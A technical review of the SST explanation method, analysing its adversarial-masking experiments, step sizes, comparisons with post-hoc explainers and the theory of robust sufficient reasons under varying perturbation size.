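Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the network assigns probability 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to everything else. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss for "cat" is −0.7 with respect to the score for "cat", +0.6 for "dog" and +0.1 in total for the rest. Raising this loss therefore mostly lowers the score for "cat" and raises the score for "dog", which makes the network more confident in the prediction that the attack is supposed to change. An attack on the sufficiency of the subset would raise the loss for "dog" instead. With only two classes, the published attack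 pushes the scores of every misclassified input in exactly the opposite direction from such an attack.

This matters most early in training, when a ten-class network starting from random weights is wrong about 90% of the time. A trained MNIST network makes few mistakes, but a ResNet-50 typically misclassifies roughly a quarter of ImageNet test photographs. If the final test also attacked the correct label, many of these misclassified photographs would pass too easily and inflate the reported faithfulness. Using the network's own prediction as the target in both training and the final test avoids this problem.

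### Step size

For the main image experiments, Bassan and colleagues report $\varepsilon = 0.12$, a compromise between making the task demanding and limiting distortion of the image, and ten steps of 0.01. These steps move a pixel by at most 0.1, so a pixel that started at its original value could not reach the edge of the ball. With the random start, a pixel that the gradient always pushes the same way reaches the edge only if it starts at least 0.02 in that direction, which happens about 42% of the time. About 8% of such pixels start so far on the other side that they never get back to their original value.

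For a total travel of $T$ (up to $2\varepsilon$), the average harmful displacement is $T - T^2/4\varepsilon$. Ten steps of 0.01 give 0.079, about two thirds of $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues allowed more travel relative to $\varepsilon$, with 40 steps of 0.01 for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and 7 steps of 2 for $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

The stated step size of 0.01 also conflicts with another of Bassan and colleagues' results. They retrained the CIFAR-10 network with ten different step sizes, and the run at 5/255 (about 0.02) matches the main result to two decimal places in size, faithfulness and accuracy. A step of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, and the runs on either side of that value are not close to the main result. The main CIFAR-10 run therefore probably used 5/255, although the description of the CIFAR-10 experiments repeats the figure of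 0.01. The paper alone isn't enough to settle this, but the attack function in the released code should be. The second column below assumes ten steps in a constant direction.

| Step size | Average harmful displacement (calculated) | Share of image retained (%) | Subsets that stayed sufficient (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.036 | 12.01 | 89.47 | −0.66 |
| 2/255 | 0.066 | 19.70 | 89.90 | −2.22 |
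| 3/255 | 0.089 | 10.93 | 89.74 | −1.13 |
| 4/255 | 0.106 | 17.28 | 90.83 | −2.12 |
| 5/255 | 0.116 | 12.99 | 90.43 | −1.96 |
| 6/255 | 0.120 | 7.20 | 89.25 | −0.08 |
| 7/255 | 0.120 | 9.78 | 90.21 | −1.32 |
| 8/255 | 0.120 | 15.09 | 90.44 | −1.91 |
| 9/255 | 0.120 | 12.89 | 90.27 | −1.68 |
| 10/255 | 0.120 | 17.27 | 89.15 | −2.71 |

Bassan and colleagues conclude that the network adapts to different step sizes, and that a substantially larger step lowers accuracy. The first claim is hard to assess because they tested each network only with the step size it was trained on. The 89.47% at 1/255 was measured against an attack less than a third as strong as the one at 5/255, and the same network might do much worse against the stronger attack. The evidence for the second claim is mainly the last row. Accuracy falls nearly as much at 2/255, and hardly at all at 6/255.

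Explanation size varies between 7% and 20% with no visible trend, and some of this may be chance, since the table has one run per step size. More surprisingly, faithfulness stays within two points while the average push more than triples. Training against a stronger attack could make a network correspondingly more robust, but accuracy or explanation size would then be expected to worsen, and neither does so steadily.

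### What the attack adds to random noise

Filling the complement with random values from the same ball, instead of attacking it, is in theory a far weaker test. If the network is roughly linear near the input, and a unit change in any of $d$ free pixel values shifts the score up or down by $g$, the attack moves every value in the harmful direction and shifts the score by $dg\varepsilon$. Independent random changes mostly cancel, so their typical total shift (one standard deviation) is only $g\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The attack is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{3d}$, which is about 90 for the roughly 2,700 colour values it can change in a CIFAR-10 picture.

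At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the upper-left pixel of the toy picture is no longer robustly sufficient, because an attack on the three free pixels can make the lower row brighter by 0.2. Random changes of the same maximum size flip the answer only about once in 750 tries, so a program that trained on noise would almost never encounter the failure.

Bassan and colleagues trained networks both ways at $\varepsilon = 0.12$, and the results differ much less than this estimate would suggest:

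| Dataset | Complement in training and testing | Share of image retained (%) | Subsets that stayed sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | attack | 12.99 | 90.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 9.40 | 87.92 |
| ImageNet | attack | 0.46 | 80.88 |
| ImageNet | noise | 0.07 | 80.05 |

The faithfulness figures within each pair are not comparable, because each network faced only the kind of change it had trained on. The 87.92% is the share of subsets that survived noise, and an attack on that network could break many more. The sizes are comparable, and the attack led to larger subsets on both datasets. For CIFAR-10, though, the gap of 3.6 points is well within the variation between step sizes. (Noise training may be more stable: the run at $\tau = 0.5$ in the threshold experiment, apparently with the same settings, came within half a point on both measures.)

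The only like-for-like test is on MNIST, where Bassan and colleagues exposed both the attack-trained and noise-trained networks to both noise and attack. Under attack, subsets stayed sufficient for 99.28% of images with the attack-trained network and 98.85% with the noise-trained one. The attack-trained network's failure rate was therefore more than a third lower (0.72% against 1.15%), but both rates were low. It also retained more than twice as many pixels (1.42% against 0.65%), which may account for part of the difference. For digits at this $\varepsilon$, training with noise works nearly as well. No published figure shows how the noise-trained networks perform under attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

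The attack may also have been weaker than its settings imply. On CIFAR-10, the best network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Even if every picture it initially misclassified kept the same wrong label, only 58.5% of its predictions would have survived. With SST, a reported 90.43% of predictions survive at $\varepsilon = 0.12$, almost four times as large, although only 13% of the picture is fixed. That is possible if training concentrates most of the network's sensitivity in the fixed pixels. In the linear approximation, those pixels would have to account for about three quarters of the sensitivity just to reduce the attack to the strength that Mądry and colleagues used. If following the gradient added little to the random start, that would help explain why faithfulness is flat across step sizes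 and why the gap between attack and noise is small.

None of this proves a fault in the code, but small faults in such code can have large effects. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined SABRE, a defence that had passed peer review at a leading security conference. Correcting one line of the evaluation code reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to zero. A modified version released in response contained a second bug. Attacking the trained SST networks with an independent implementation, more steps and several random starts would be an easy check.

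### Training time

An ordinary training step runs the network forward once and backward once. With robust masking and ten attack steps, the program does this twelve times: once for the clean pass, ten times for the attack and once for the masked pass. The attack passes are somewhat cheaper because they need gradients only for the input and not for the weights. If a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, and half of that goes to the weight gradients, a step should take almost nine times as long as usual. Bassan and colleagues measured somewhat less:

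| Dataset | Standard training | Robust masking | Ratio of total times | Ratio per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 311 s | 1,797 s | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 477 s | 3,159 s | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | 20.6 h | 79.7 h | 3.9 | 7.6 |

The total time for ImageNet makes the method look faster than it is, because the SST run made only 22 passes through the data, while the standard run made 43. Training with noise takes far less time than training with the attack. On MNIST, training with noise took 181 seconds in all, less than standard training, because the best run used a learning rate ten times higher and finished after 11 passes.

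Once training is over, producing an explanation takes almost no time. SIS needs about 262 seconds to explain one ImageNet prediction, so the extra 59 hours of training would be enough for about 810 such searches. The extra training therefore saves time overall for someone who needs explanations for thousands of photographs, but not for someone who wants to examine a few dozen mistakes.

There are also ways to reduce the computation the attack requires. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes attacking only some of the examples in each batch, such as those near the boundary between two classes, and training on the others unchanged. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this cut the computation used to generate attacks by up to half, with robustness similar to or better than that of full PGD training. Those experiments attacked whole images. In SST, the complement of examples that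 aren't attacked would still have to be filled with something to compute the faithfulness loss, and noise would be an obvious choice.

### Why text does not admit the same attack

PGD needs features that can change by small amounts, such as a pixel whose brightness can go from 0.50 to 0.51. Words can't change this way. A language model such as BERT stores each token as a number in a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, and neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so an $\varepsilon$-ball around a token's number has no useful meaning.

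The model converts each token into a vector of several hundred numbers before processing it, and one can compute gradients with respect to these vectors. But a small step from the vector for "good" generally leads to a point that represents no token. Resistance to such steps would therefore concern inputs that no text can produce. It might not cover replacing "good" with "bad", because the vector for "bad" may lie well outside a small ball around the vector for "good".

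An attack on text has to search among token substitutions. Trying every single-token replacement in a 100-token review would take about 3 million runs of the network, and the attack would then have to choose a second token to replace. A practical attack would need a shortlist of candidates, so a subset would count as sufficient only against the replacements on that list.

Bassan and colleagues report no robust faithfulness for text, and the random tokens in their training are a poor substitute for a worst case. If any of 20 negating words in a certain position would reverse the classification of a film review, a random token would be one of them only about once in 1,500 draws, and the IMDB network was trained on each review only three times.

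The business-process logs that Bassan, Gur and colleagues used present a similar obstacle. Each event enters the network as a row in which a single 1 among zeros marks the event's type. If that 1 becomes 0.88, the row no longer represents a possible event. Each row also contains five other features, and PGD could attack any that are continuous.

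## Results against methods that search after training

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with Anchors, SIS and gradient search on three image datasets. They used a feed-forward network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units for MNIST, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs for ImageNet. SST trained each network with robust masking at $\varepsilon = 0.12$. The three post-hoc methods explained separate, normally trained networks with no explanation output, and each method had ten minutes per prediction. Faithfulness here is the share of test images for which the prediction stayed the same under a PGD attack on the complement.

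| Dataset | Method | Share of image retained (%) | Subsets that stayed sufficient (%) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SST | 1.42 | 99.28 | about 0.000001 |
| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | SIS | 2.35 | 98.08 | 4.34 |
| MNIST | Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.56 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | SST | 12.99 | 90.43 | about 0.00001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.88 | 86.47 | 0.8 |
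| CIFAR-10 | SIS | 0.87 | 84.64 | 195 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient search | 60.70 | 92.41 | 14.6 |
| ImageNet | SST | 0.46 | 80.88 | about 0.0001 |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.29 | 88.94 | 119 |
| ImageNet | SIS | 0.15 | 77.32 | 262 |
| ImageNet | Gradient search | 78.97 | 90.92 | 267 |

SST is clearly best only on MNIST, where it kept the fewest pixels (about 11, against 18 for SIS) and failed least often. On CIFAR-10 it beat Anchors on both measures, but SIS kept far fewer pixels and gradient search was more faithful. On ImageNet, SST was 8 points less faithful than Anchors and 10 points less faithful than gradient search, but they kept 44 and 172 times as many pixels, so the table can't show which method would do best at equal size. SST also raised the networks' accuracy by 0.15 points on MNIST and lowered it by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Lower weights on the other two losses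 would preserve accuracy, as Bassan and colleagues note, but the explanations might get worse.

They conclude that SST's explanations are "consistently smaller or more faithful (or both)". This is true of the image results, but it is a fairly weak claim, since it would also be true of two equally good methods if one gave smaller explanations and the other more faithful ones. The speed advantage is much clearer, although the SST times in the table are presumably averages over large batches.

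The settings of the competing methods also matter, especially for SIS. If its score threshold was above one half, every subset it returned should preserve the prediction when the rest of the image is masked. But on MNIST, where the test masked the rest of the image with black, only 46.1% of SIS subsets preserved the prediction. Either the threshold was lower, which allows another class to score higher, or the search masked pixels with something other than black. Bassan and colleagues don't list an SIS threshold among their settings.

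A low threshold would also help explain the tiny subsets on ImageNet. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used a faster version of SIS that ranks pixels by their gradients and removes many at a time. Their Inception v3 network for ImageNet needed 9.14% of the image on average to stay 90% confident, about 60 times the 0.15% in the table. The networks differ, but this suggests SIS with a stricter threshold would have returned larger and probably more faithful subsets.

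### Three kinds of masking on MNIST

Bassan and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with either random noise or an all-black baseline in the complement, and tested each network on all three kinds of change. The last three columns give the percentage of subsets that stayed sufficient.

| Method | Share of image retained (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Under attack | Under noise | On black |
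|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, trained with attack | 1.42 | +0.15 | 99.28 | 99.32 | 11.82 |
| SST, trained with noise | 0.65 | +0.36 | 98.85 | 99.11 | 8.16 |
| SST, trained with black | 23.69 | −1.26 | 98.91 | 98.38 | 96.52 |
| Anchors | 8.98 | – | 97.51 | 91.06 | 16.06 |
| SIS | 2.35 | – | 98.08 | 90.72 | 46.10 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 | – | 97.56 | 94.11 | 16.72 |

Subsets from the attack-trained network almost never fail under attack or noise, but on a black background they preserve the prediction only 11.82% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Eleven pixels alone are far too few to identify a digit. They suffice under the attack because the other 773 pixels stay within 0.12 of their true values and still show the digit. On the black-background test, SST does worse than any post-hoc method does on an ordinary network.

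Training with black gives subsets that pass all three tests at least 96% of the time, but the explanations are much larger and accuracy is lower. Bassan and colleagues attribute these drawbacks to the baseline, which produces pictures far from the training data. Short training may also contribute, since the selected run made only two passes through the data, compared with 49 for the attack and 11 for noise. Explanations start at about half the image and shrink during training, so a longer run might have made them smaller and recovered some of the accuracy.

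On CIFAR-10, training with black left the explanation covering 50.8% of the image, almost exactly the arbitrary half at which training starts. Even so, 89.77% of the subsets were sufficient. If the choice of pixels remained arbitrary, the network must have learned to classify from whichever half it received.

### An oddly mild attack

The post-hoc methods do surprisingly well in the attack column, which is another sign that the attack may have been weaker than expected from its settings. When SIS fixed 18 pixels of a digit and the attack could change the other 766, an ordinary network kept its prediction 98% of the time. On ImageNet, 77% of predictions stayed the same with only about 75 of 50,176 pixels fixed. Ordinary networks usually lose nearly all their accuracy under a PGD attack of this size.

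In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a verifier to find subset-minimal robust sufficient reasons for a small feed-forward MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, less than half the 0.12 used for SST, only 4% of correctly classified digits needed no fixed pixels. The others needed 177 on average, or 23% of the image. The networks differ, and a verifier can find failures that PGD misses. A smaller sufficient subset may also exist for some digits. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 177 pixels at 0.05 and SST's 18 pixels at 0.12.

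The noise results also suggest that the attack was weak. With SIS subsets, noise changed 9.28% of the ordinary network's predictions, while the attack changed only 1.92%. Bassan and colleagues describe both as bounded changes. If the bound was the same, the attack should have changed more predictions than the noise. Either the noise covered a wider range or the attack's gradient steps had very little effect.

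If the attack was weak, the attack column mostly measures resistance to mild noise, both for SST and for the other methods. A stronger attack would then lower all the figures, probably most for the ordinary networks. The size of SST's drop would depend on whether its training used the same weak attack.

### Text and pixel patches

For text, Bassan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and to judge whether one SNLI sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They ran no attack on text, so all results concern baseline sufficiency (MASK tokens in the complement) or probabilistic sufficiency (random tokens). They ran Anchors in two versions, the second of which replaces words with similar ones. The table's MASK and random columns give the percentage of subsets that stayed sufficient with each filling.

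| Method | IMDB: size (%) | IMDB: MASK | IMDB: random | SNLI: size (%) | SNLI: MASK | SNLI: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, trained with MASK | 28.96 | 98.05 | 75.70 | 39.00 | 95.88 | 44.81 |
| SST, trained with random tokens | 49.70 | 77.70 | 95.67 | 53.69 | 93.12 | 95.35 |
| Anchors | 1.12 | 39.60 | 89.10 | 10.00 | 40.24 | 35.24 |
| Anchors, similar words | 1.16 | 23.37 | 89.14 | 18.00 | 33.94 | 28.55 |
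| SIS | 22.57 | 97.89 | 88.97 | 12.74 | 49.29 | 44.84 |

SST lost less than one point of accuracy in all four runs and took about a thousandth of a second per explanation, against 15 to 161 seconds for the other methods. Its explanations were larger than all of theirs. On IMDB with the MASK filling, SIS was almost as faithful (97.89% against 98.05%) and kept fewer words, so SST's main advantage there is speed. Bassan and colleagues emphasise the contrast with the similar-words version of Anchors, which scored 23%. But Anchors did not search for subsets that survive the MASK filling, and its two versions ran out of time on 20% and 12% of reviews.

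SST's advantage in faithfulness depends heavily on using the same filling in testing as in training. On IMDB with random tokens, the MASK-trained network scores 75.7%, well below SIS and both versions of Anchors on an ordinary BERT. On SNLI with random tokens, it scores almost the same as SIS, and neither is far above the one third expected from guessing among three answers. However, the SNLI network trained with random tokens still reaches 93.12% with MASK. Bassan and colleagues suggest changing the kind of masking from batch to batch so that the subsets hold more generally, but they haven't tested this.

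The image networks that selected patches of 2 by 2 pixels gave explanations that may be easier to read than scattered pixels. On MNIST, 90.53% of these subsets were sufficient and accuracy fell by 0.34 points. On CIFAR-10, 91.74% were sufficient and accuracy fell by 4.54 points. The explanations were larger, which is unsurprising because a patch of four pixels adds only one score to the cardinality loss. More surprisingly, the failure rate on MNIST rose from 0.72% to 9.47% even though the network kept three times as many pixels. A new search over $\xi$ and the learning rate might lower the failure rate.

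### Robust training or learned selection

SST differs from methods that search after training in two ways. It selects pixels with a trained output instead of a search, and the network it explains was trained on mixed inputs. An ordinary network and an SST network could receive the same 11 pixels and still differ in how often the prediction stays the same. A higher faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that SST selects better pixels.

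On MNIST, the choice of which pixels to fix could hardly matter much. Ordinary adversarial training gives high accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with no pixels fixed. At 0.12, a network trained this way would probably keep nearly all its predictions, so fixing the 11 pixels would add little.

One could separate the two effects by leaving a trained SST network unchanged and attacking it with different subsets fixed:

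- the subset that the network selected
- no pixels
- the same number of random pixels
- a subset of similar size that SIS or Anchors found on this network

One experiment, which needs no further training, would compare the selected subset with random pixels and with the SIS subset. If the selected subset did no better than random pixels, the network's robustness would explain the result. If it beat random pixels but not the SIS subset, the choice of pixels would matter, but learning to choose them would only save time. A second experiment would train another network with random subsets of the same size fixed during the attack, to see whether learned selection produces a better classifier. No one appears to have published either experiment for SST.

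The closest partial evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who repeated their MNIST analysis on an adversarially trained copy of the network. After each pass through the data, they replaced a random half of the training images with PGD examples. Neither network learned to select pixels, and the same program found the explanations for both. The share of correctly classified digits that needed no fixed pixels rose from 4% to 52.3%, while the average explanation for the others fell from 177 to 128 pixels. If the digits that needed no fixed pixels are counted as zero, the average for all correctly classified digits fell from about 170 to 61 pixels, a reduction of almost two thirds from adversarial training alone. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

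*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) gives similar evidence for methods that score each feature. Adversarial training concentrated the scores on fewer features in models that had no output for selecting features.

There is also evidence that selection can matter a great deal when the test blanks out the complement. Carter, Jain and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels of each CIFAR-10 picture and set the rest to zero. A ResNet-20 trained on full pictures classified 92.48% correctly when a SIS-style search chose the pixels, but only 9.98% when they were chosen at random. A network trained on random 5% subsets reached 50.25% on such subsets. Training on masked pictures thus raised accuracy with random pixels from chance to about half, and accuracy with well-chosen pixels was another 42 points higher. A bounded attack leaves most of the picture recognisable,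 so selection probably matters much less there.

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) describes a related method, which trains a network so that its confidence rises quickly as the pixels ranked most important return to the image and drops quickly as they are removed. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned this way did significantly better than an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the measure of rising confidence, and as well or better on the measure of falling confidence. This held for rankings from both LIME and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions. Training for explanations thus brought a gain that robustness alone did not, though neither measure involves an attack on the remaining pixels.

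### Business processes and later methods

The main published application of SST is the 2025 work on business processes, in which Bassan, Gur and colleagues used the support tickets and logs of incidents at Volvo IT and of loan applications and loan offers at a Dutch bank. The SST network was 13 points more accurate than a standard LSTM on the support tickets (79.9% against 66.9%) and within four points of it on the other three logs. Tuning may partly explain the gain, because SST was tuned over five learning rates, while the standard LSTM apparently used a single one from earlier work.

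The table compares SST's explanations with those that Anchors found for the standard LSTM. The last column subtracts the event numbers, one for each possible position in the log, because SST always keeps them and counts them in the explanation. Figures in brackets are for the search limited to small $\xi$.

| Log | Anchors finished in ten minutes (%) | Anchors sufficient, of all cases (%) | SST sufficient (%) | Features SST selected (calculated) |
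|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 95.26 | 15.74 | 41.36 (73.68) | 1 (8) |
| Loan applications | 25.60 | 4.15 | 63.54 (63.54) | 29 (29) |
| Volvo incidents | 4.26 | 2.22 | 48.01 (60.59) | 2 (41) |
| Loan offers | 100.00 | 8.78 | 67.35 (80.80) | 1 (3) |

SST does far better on every log and takes under 0.006 seconds to produce an explanation, while Anchors took between 18 and 291 seconds on average. But SST had every event number fixed automatically, while Anchors apparently had to select event numbers to keep them fixed. One Anchors explanation contains only one event number, so the test could change the others. For the support tickets, 15 of the 16 features in an average SST explanation were event numbers, so the network itself selected about one. Many of these explanations must have contained few or no features besides event numbers.

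Bassan, Gur and colleagues also write that on every log, fewer than 20% of Anchors explanations were sufficient, but their results show 52% for the Volvo incidents, counting only the few cases in which Anchors finished. The comparison has the same confound as the image experiments. They suggest a study with business analysts as a next step, because faithfulness alone doesn't show whether the explanations are useful.

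There seems to be little other direct follow-up, and a university record lists only three Scopus citations of Bassan and colleagues. Several newer methods train a network to produce masks but test them less severely than an attack would. *EXP-CAM* (2025) trains a mask generator for a classifier and checks that the prediction survives random noise outside the mask. On MNIST, its masks keep about 1–2% of the pixels while preserving the label and the classifier's confidence. SST's explanations are about the same size, so digit explanations can be this small without adversarial training.

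*From Attribution to Action* (2025) also trains the classifier. It trains a ResNet-18 alone for 200 iterations, then alternates between training it and a small mask network for another 100. One of its metrics is the drop in performance when only the highlighted regions remain, which is closer to baseline sufficiency than to robust sufficiency.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) masks the image before classifying it. The classifier never receives the hidden regions, so the method doesn't need a separate masked pass like SST's. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the masks often covered more regions than post-hoc methods highlighted, possibly because the mask generator runs before there is a predicted class to explain. However, the mask generator receives the whole image, so the shape of a mask could itself reveal the answer.

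## How perturbation size changes what counts as sufficient

The main SST image results all used $\varepsilon = 0.12$. A different $\varepsilon$ would have changed the test each subset had to pass. It would also have changed the network, because SST trains against the same perturbations. If the network and input are fixed and only $\varepsilon$ varies, most of the effect follows from the definition of robust sufficiency.

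### Why sufficiency carries over to smaller perturbations

Suppose a subset $S$ is sufficient at $\varepsilon$, and let $\delta$ be smaller than $\varepsilon$. Any input within distance $\delta$ of $x$ is also within distance $\varepsilon$, so the smaller ball lies inside the larger one:

$$B_p^{\delta}(x) \subseteq B_p^{\varepsilon}(x).$$

The prediction holds for every mixed input that takes its complement from the larger ball, including those that take it from the smaller one, so $S$ is sufficient at $\delta$. The argument works for any classifier and any norm. Huang and Marques-Silva state the same fact in terms of attacks. If changing a set of features can change the prediction at one distance, it can also do so at every larger distance.

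The size $k(\varepsilon)$ of the smallest sufficient subset therefore never decreases as $\varepsilon$ grows. If $k(\varepsilon)$ were less than $k(\delta)$ for some $\delta < \varepsilon$, the smallest sufficient subset at $\varepsilon$ would also be sufficient at $\delta$, contradicting the minimality of $k(\delta)$. The size can stay constant over a long range of $\varepsilon$ and then jump. For pixels between 0 and 1 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it stops growing by $\varepsilon = 1$, because the ball then contains every possible image.

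A subset that is sufficient at 0.12 is thus also sufficient at 0.05, but it may fail at 0.13.

### When the empty subset is enough

If $S$ is empty, the mixed input is $z$, and the definition requires every $z$ in the ball to get the same prediction as $x$. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when $x$ has no adversarial example within $\varepsilon$. In that case, it is also the only subset-minimal reason, because every other subset contains it.

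So $k(\varepsilon)$ is zero until the ball reaches the nearest adversarial example, and at least one after that. A robust sufficient reason is a set of features that, when held fixed, leaves no adversarial examples in the ball. A feature can matter a great deal to the classifier and still be left out, if no allowed change to it is enough to change the prediction once the listed features are fixed.

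Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give a small example with two features. When $x_1$ is at most 1, the classifier outputs 1 if $x_1$ is at least about 0.695 and 0 otherwise, regardless of $x_2$. For the input $(0,1)$, the output is 0, and the reason for it is empty at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\{1\}$ at 0.7 and above. The reason changes at about 0.695, the distance from $x_1 = 0$ to the threshold. If $x_1$ started at 0.7 instead, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.006 would be enough to flip the output, so an $\varepsilon$ far too small to produce a non-empty reason for one input can be large enough for another.

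They also prove that no choice of $\varepsilon$ makes a classifier robust everywhere, unless it always gives the same answer. Draw a straight line between two inputs with different predictions. Somewhere along it the prediction changes, and an input at that point has neighbours with a different prediction at arbitrarily small distances. The empty set can't be sufficient there. (This assumes features that can take any real value. If brightness comes in discrete levels, $\varepsilon$ has to be at least one level.)

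### A linear example

Take a classifier that multiplies four features by the weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, adds the results and a constant, and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. For the input in question, the score is 1.5. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attack can lower the score by up to $\varepsilon$ times the weight of each free feature. If we ignore any limits on the features' range, a subset $S$ is sufficient exactly when

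$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in \bar S} |w_i| < 1.5 .$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest drop with nothing retained | Weights in the smallest sufficient subset | Largest drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.9 | none | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.875 | 4 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 4, 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.5 |

The smallest sufficient subset is empty below $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It contains one feature up to about 0.43, two up to 1, three up to 3, and all four beyond that. At $\varepsilon = 1$, keeping only the features with weights 4 and 2 narrowly fails, because the other two can lower the score by exactly 1.5.

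The features with the largest weights always form a smallest sufficient subset here, because replacing a small-weight feature in a subset with a larger-weight one from outside it can only reduce the damage an attack can do. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) proves a similar result for additive models built from small neural networks, one per feature. In those models, the ranking depends on how far each feature can push the score toward the decision boundary within $\varepsilon$.

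In such models, the ranking of features can change with $\varepsilon$. The output may barely change when a feature moves slightly from its actual value but drop sharply when it moves further, so the feature ranks last at a small $\varepsilon$ and first at a large one. The smallest sufficient subset at the larger $\varepsilon$ has at least as many features as the smallest one at the smaller $\varepsilon$, but it needn't include all the same features.

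### A search can return fewer features at a larger perturbation size

The size of the smallest sufficient subset never decreases as $\varepsilon$ increases. For ordinary neural networks, however, searches with a verifier usually find only a subset-minimal sufficient subset, whose size can decrease as $\varepsilon$ increases.

The linear classifier shows this. The search starts with all four features retained and tries to release them one at a time, beginning with the largest weight. At $\varepsilon = 0.35$, releasing the feature with weight 4 allows a drop of 1.4, which is safe. Also releasing even the feature with weight 0.5 would raise the total to 1.575, which is too much, so the search retains the other three. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, releasing the feature with weight 4 would allow a drop of 1.6, so the search retains it and releases the other three, which together allow a drop of only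 1.4. Increasing $\varepsilon$ therefore shrinks the result from three features to one, and the two subsets have no feature in common. A search beginning with the smallest weight would have found the one-feature subset at both values of $\varepsilon$.

### The choice of norm

In the three-feature example from Huang and Marques-Silva, the classifier outputs 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. For the input $(1,1,1)$, fixing $x_1$ is sufficient within an $\ell_1$ distance of 1. Without a distance limit, the only sufficient reason is all three features, because an attack can change the output by moving $x_1$ to 2 if it is free, or by raising $x_2$ or $x_3$ above 3 if either is free.

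The nearest adversarial examples are closer than $x_1 = 0$ or $x_1 = 2$, since lowering $x_1$ to just under 0.5 already breaks the second condition. One can work out the size of the smallest reason at every distance:

| Size of the smallest reason | $\ell_1$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0.5 | up to 1/3 |
| 1 | above 0.5, up to 2 | above 1/3, up to 1 |
| 2 | never | above 1, up to 2 |
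| 3 | above 2 | above 2 |

Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the size of the sufficient reason jumps from one to three. All features share one budget, so once the attack can raise $x_2$ and $x_3$ by more than 2 in total, fixing $x_2$ doesn't help, because the attack can use the whole budget on $x_3$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each feature has its own budget, so fixing $x_2$ removes its contribution. Values of $\varepsilon$ under different norms are therefore not comparable.

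### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva call these subset-minimal reasons *distance-restricted* explanations and pair them with *contrastive explanations*. A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features that an attack can change, within $\varepsilon$ and with all other features fixed, to get a different prediction. It explains why the model did not make another prediction, whereas a sufficient reason explains why it made this one.

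The sufficient reasons are exactly the *minimal hitting sets* of the contrastive explanations. Each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

A sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with one of them, all the features in that explanation would be free, and an attack could change them to flip the prediction. Conversely, suppose a subset shares a feature with every contrastive explanation but isn't sufficient. Some attack on its complement must then flip the prediction, and the features changed include a contrastive explanation that lies entirely in the complement, which contradicts the assumption. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore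 the minimal subsets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation.

For the linear classifier, with features named by their weights and a score of zero counting as a changed prediction, the two lists are:

| $\varepsilon$ | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | none | the empty set |
| 0.25 | {4, 2} | {4}; {2} |
| 0.5 | {4}; {2, 1} | {4, 2}; {4, 1} |
| 1 | {4}; {2}; {1, 0.5} | {4, 2, 1}; {4, 2, 0.5} |

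As $\varepsilon$ grows, the attack can change the answer with fewer features, so the contrastive explanations get shorter and a sufficient reason must block more of them. At $\varepsilon = 0.12$ there are no contrastive explanations. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) points out that the duality still holds here, since the empty set trivially meets the requirement to block every contrastive explanation.

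The duality helps list all the reasons for a prediction instead of just one. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, so each contrastive explanation that a program finds narrows the search.

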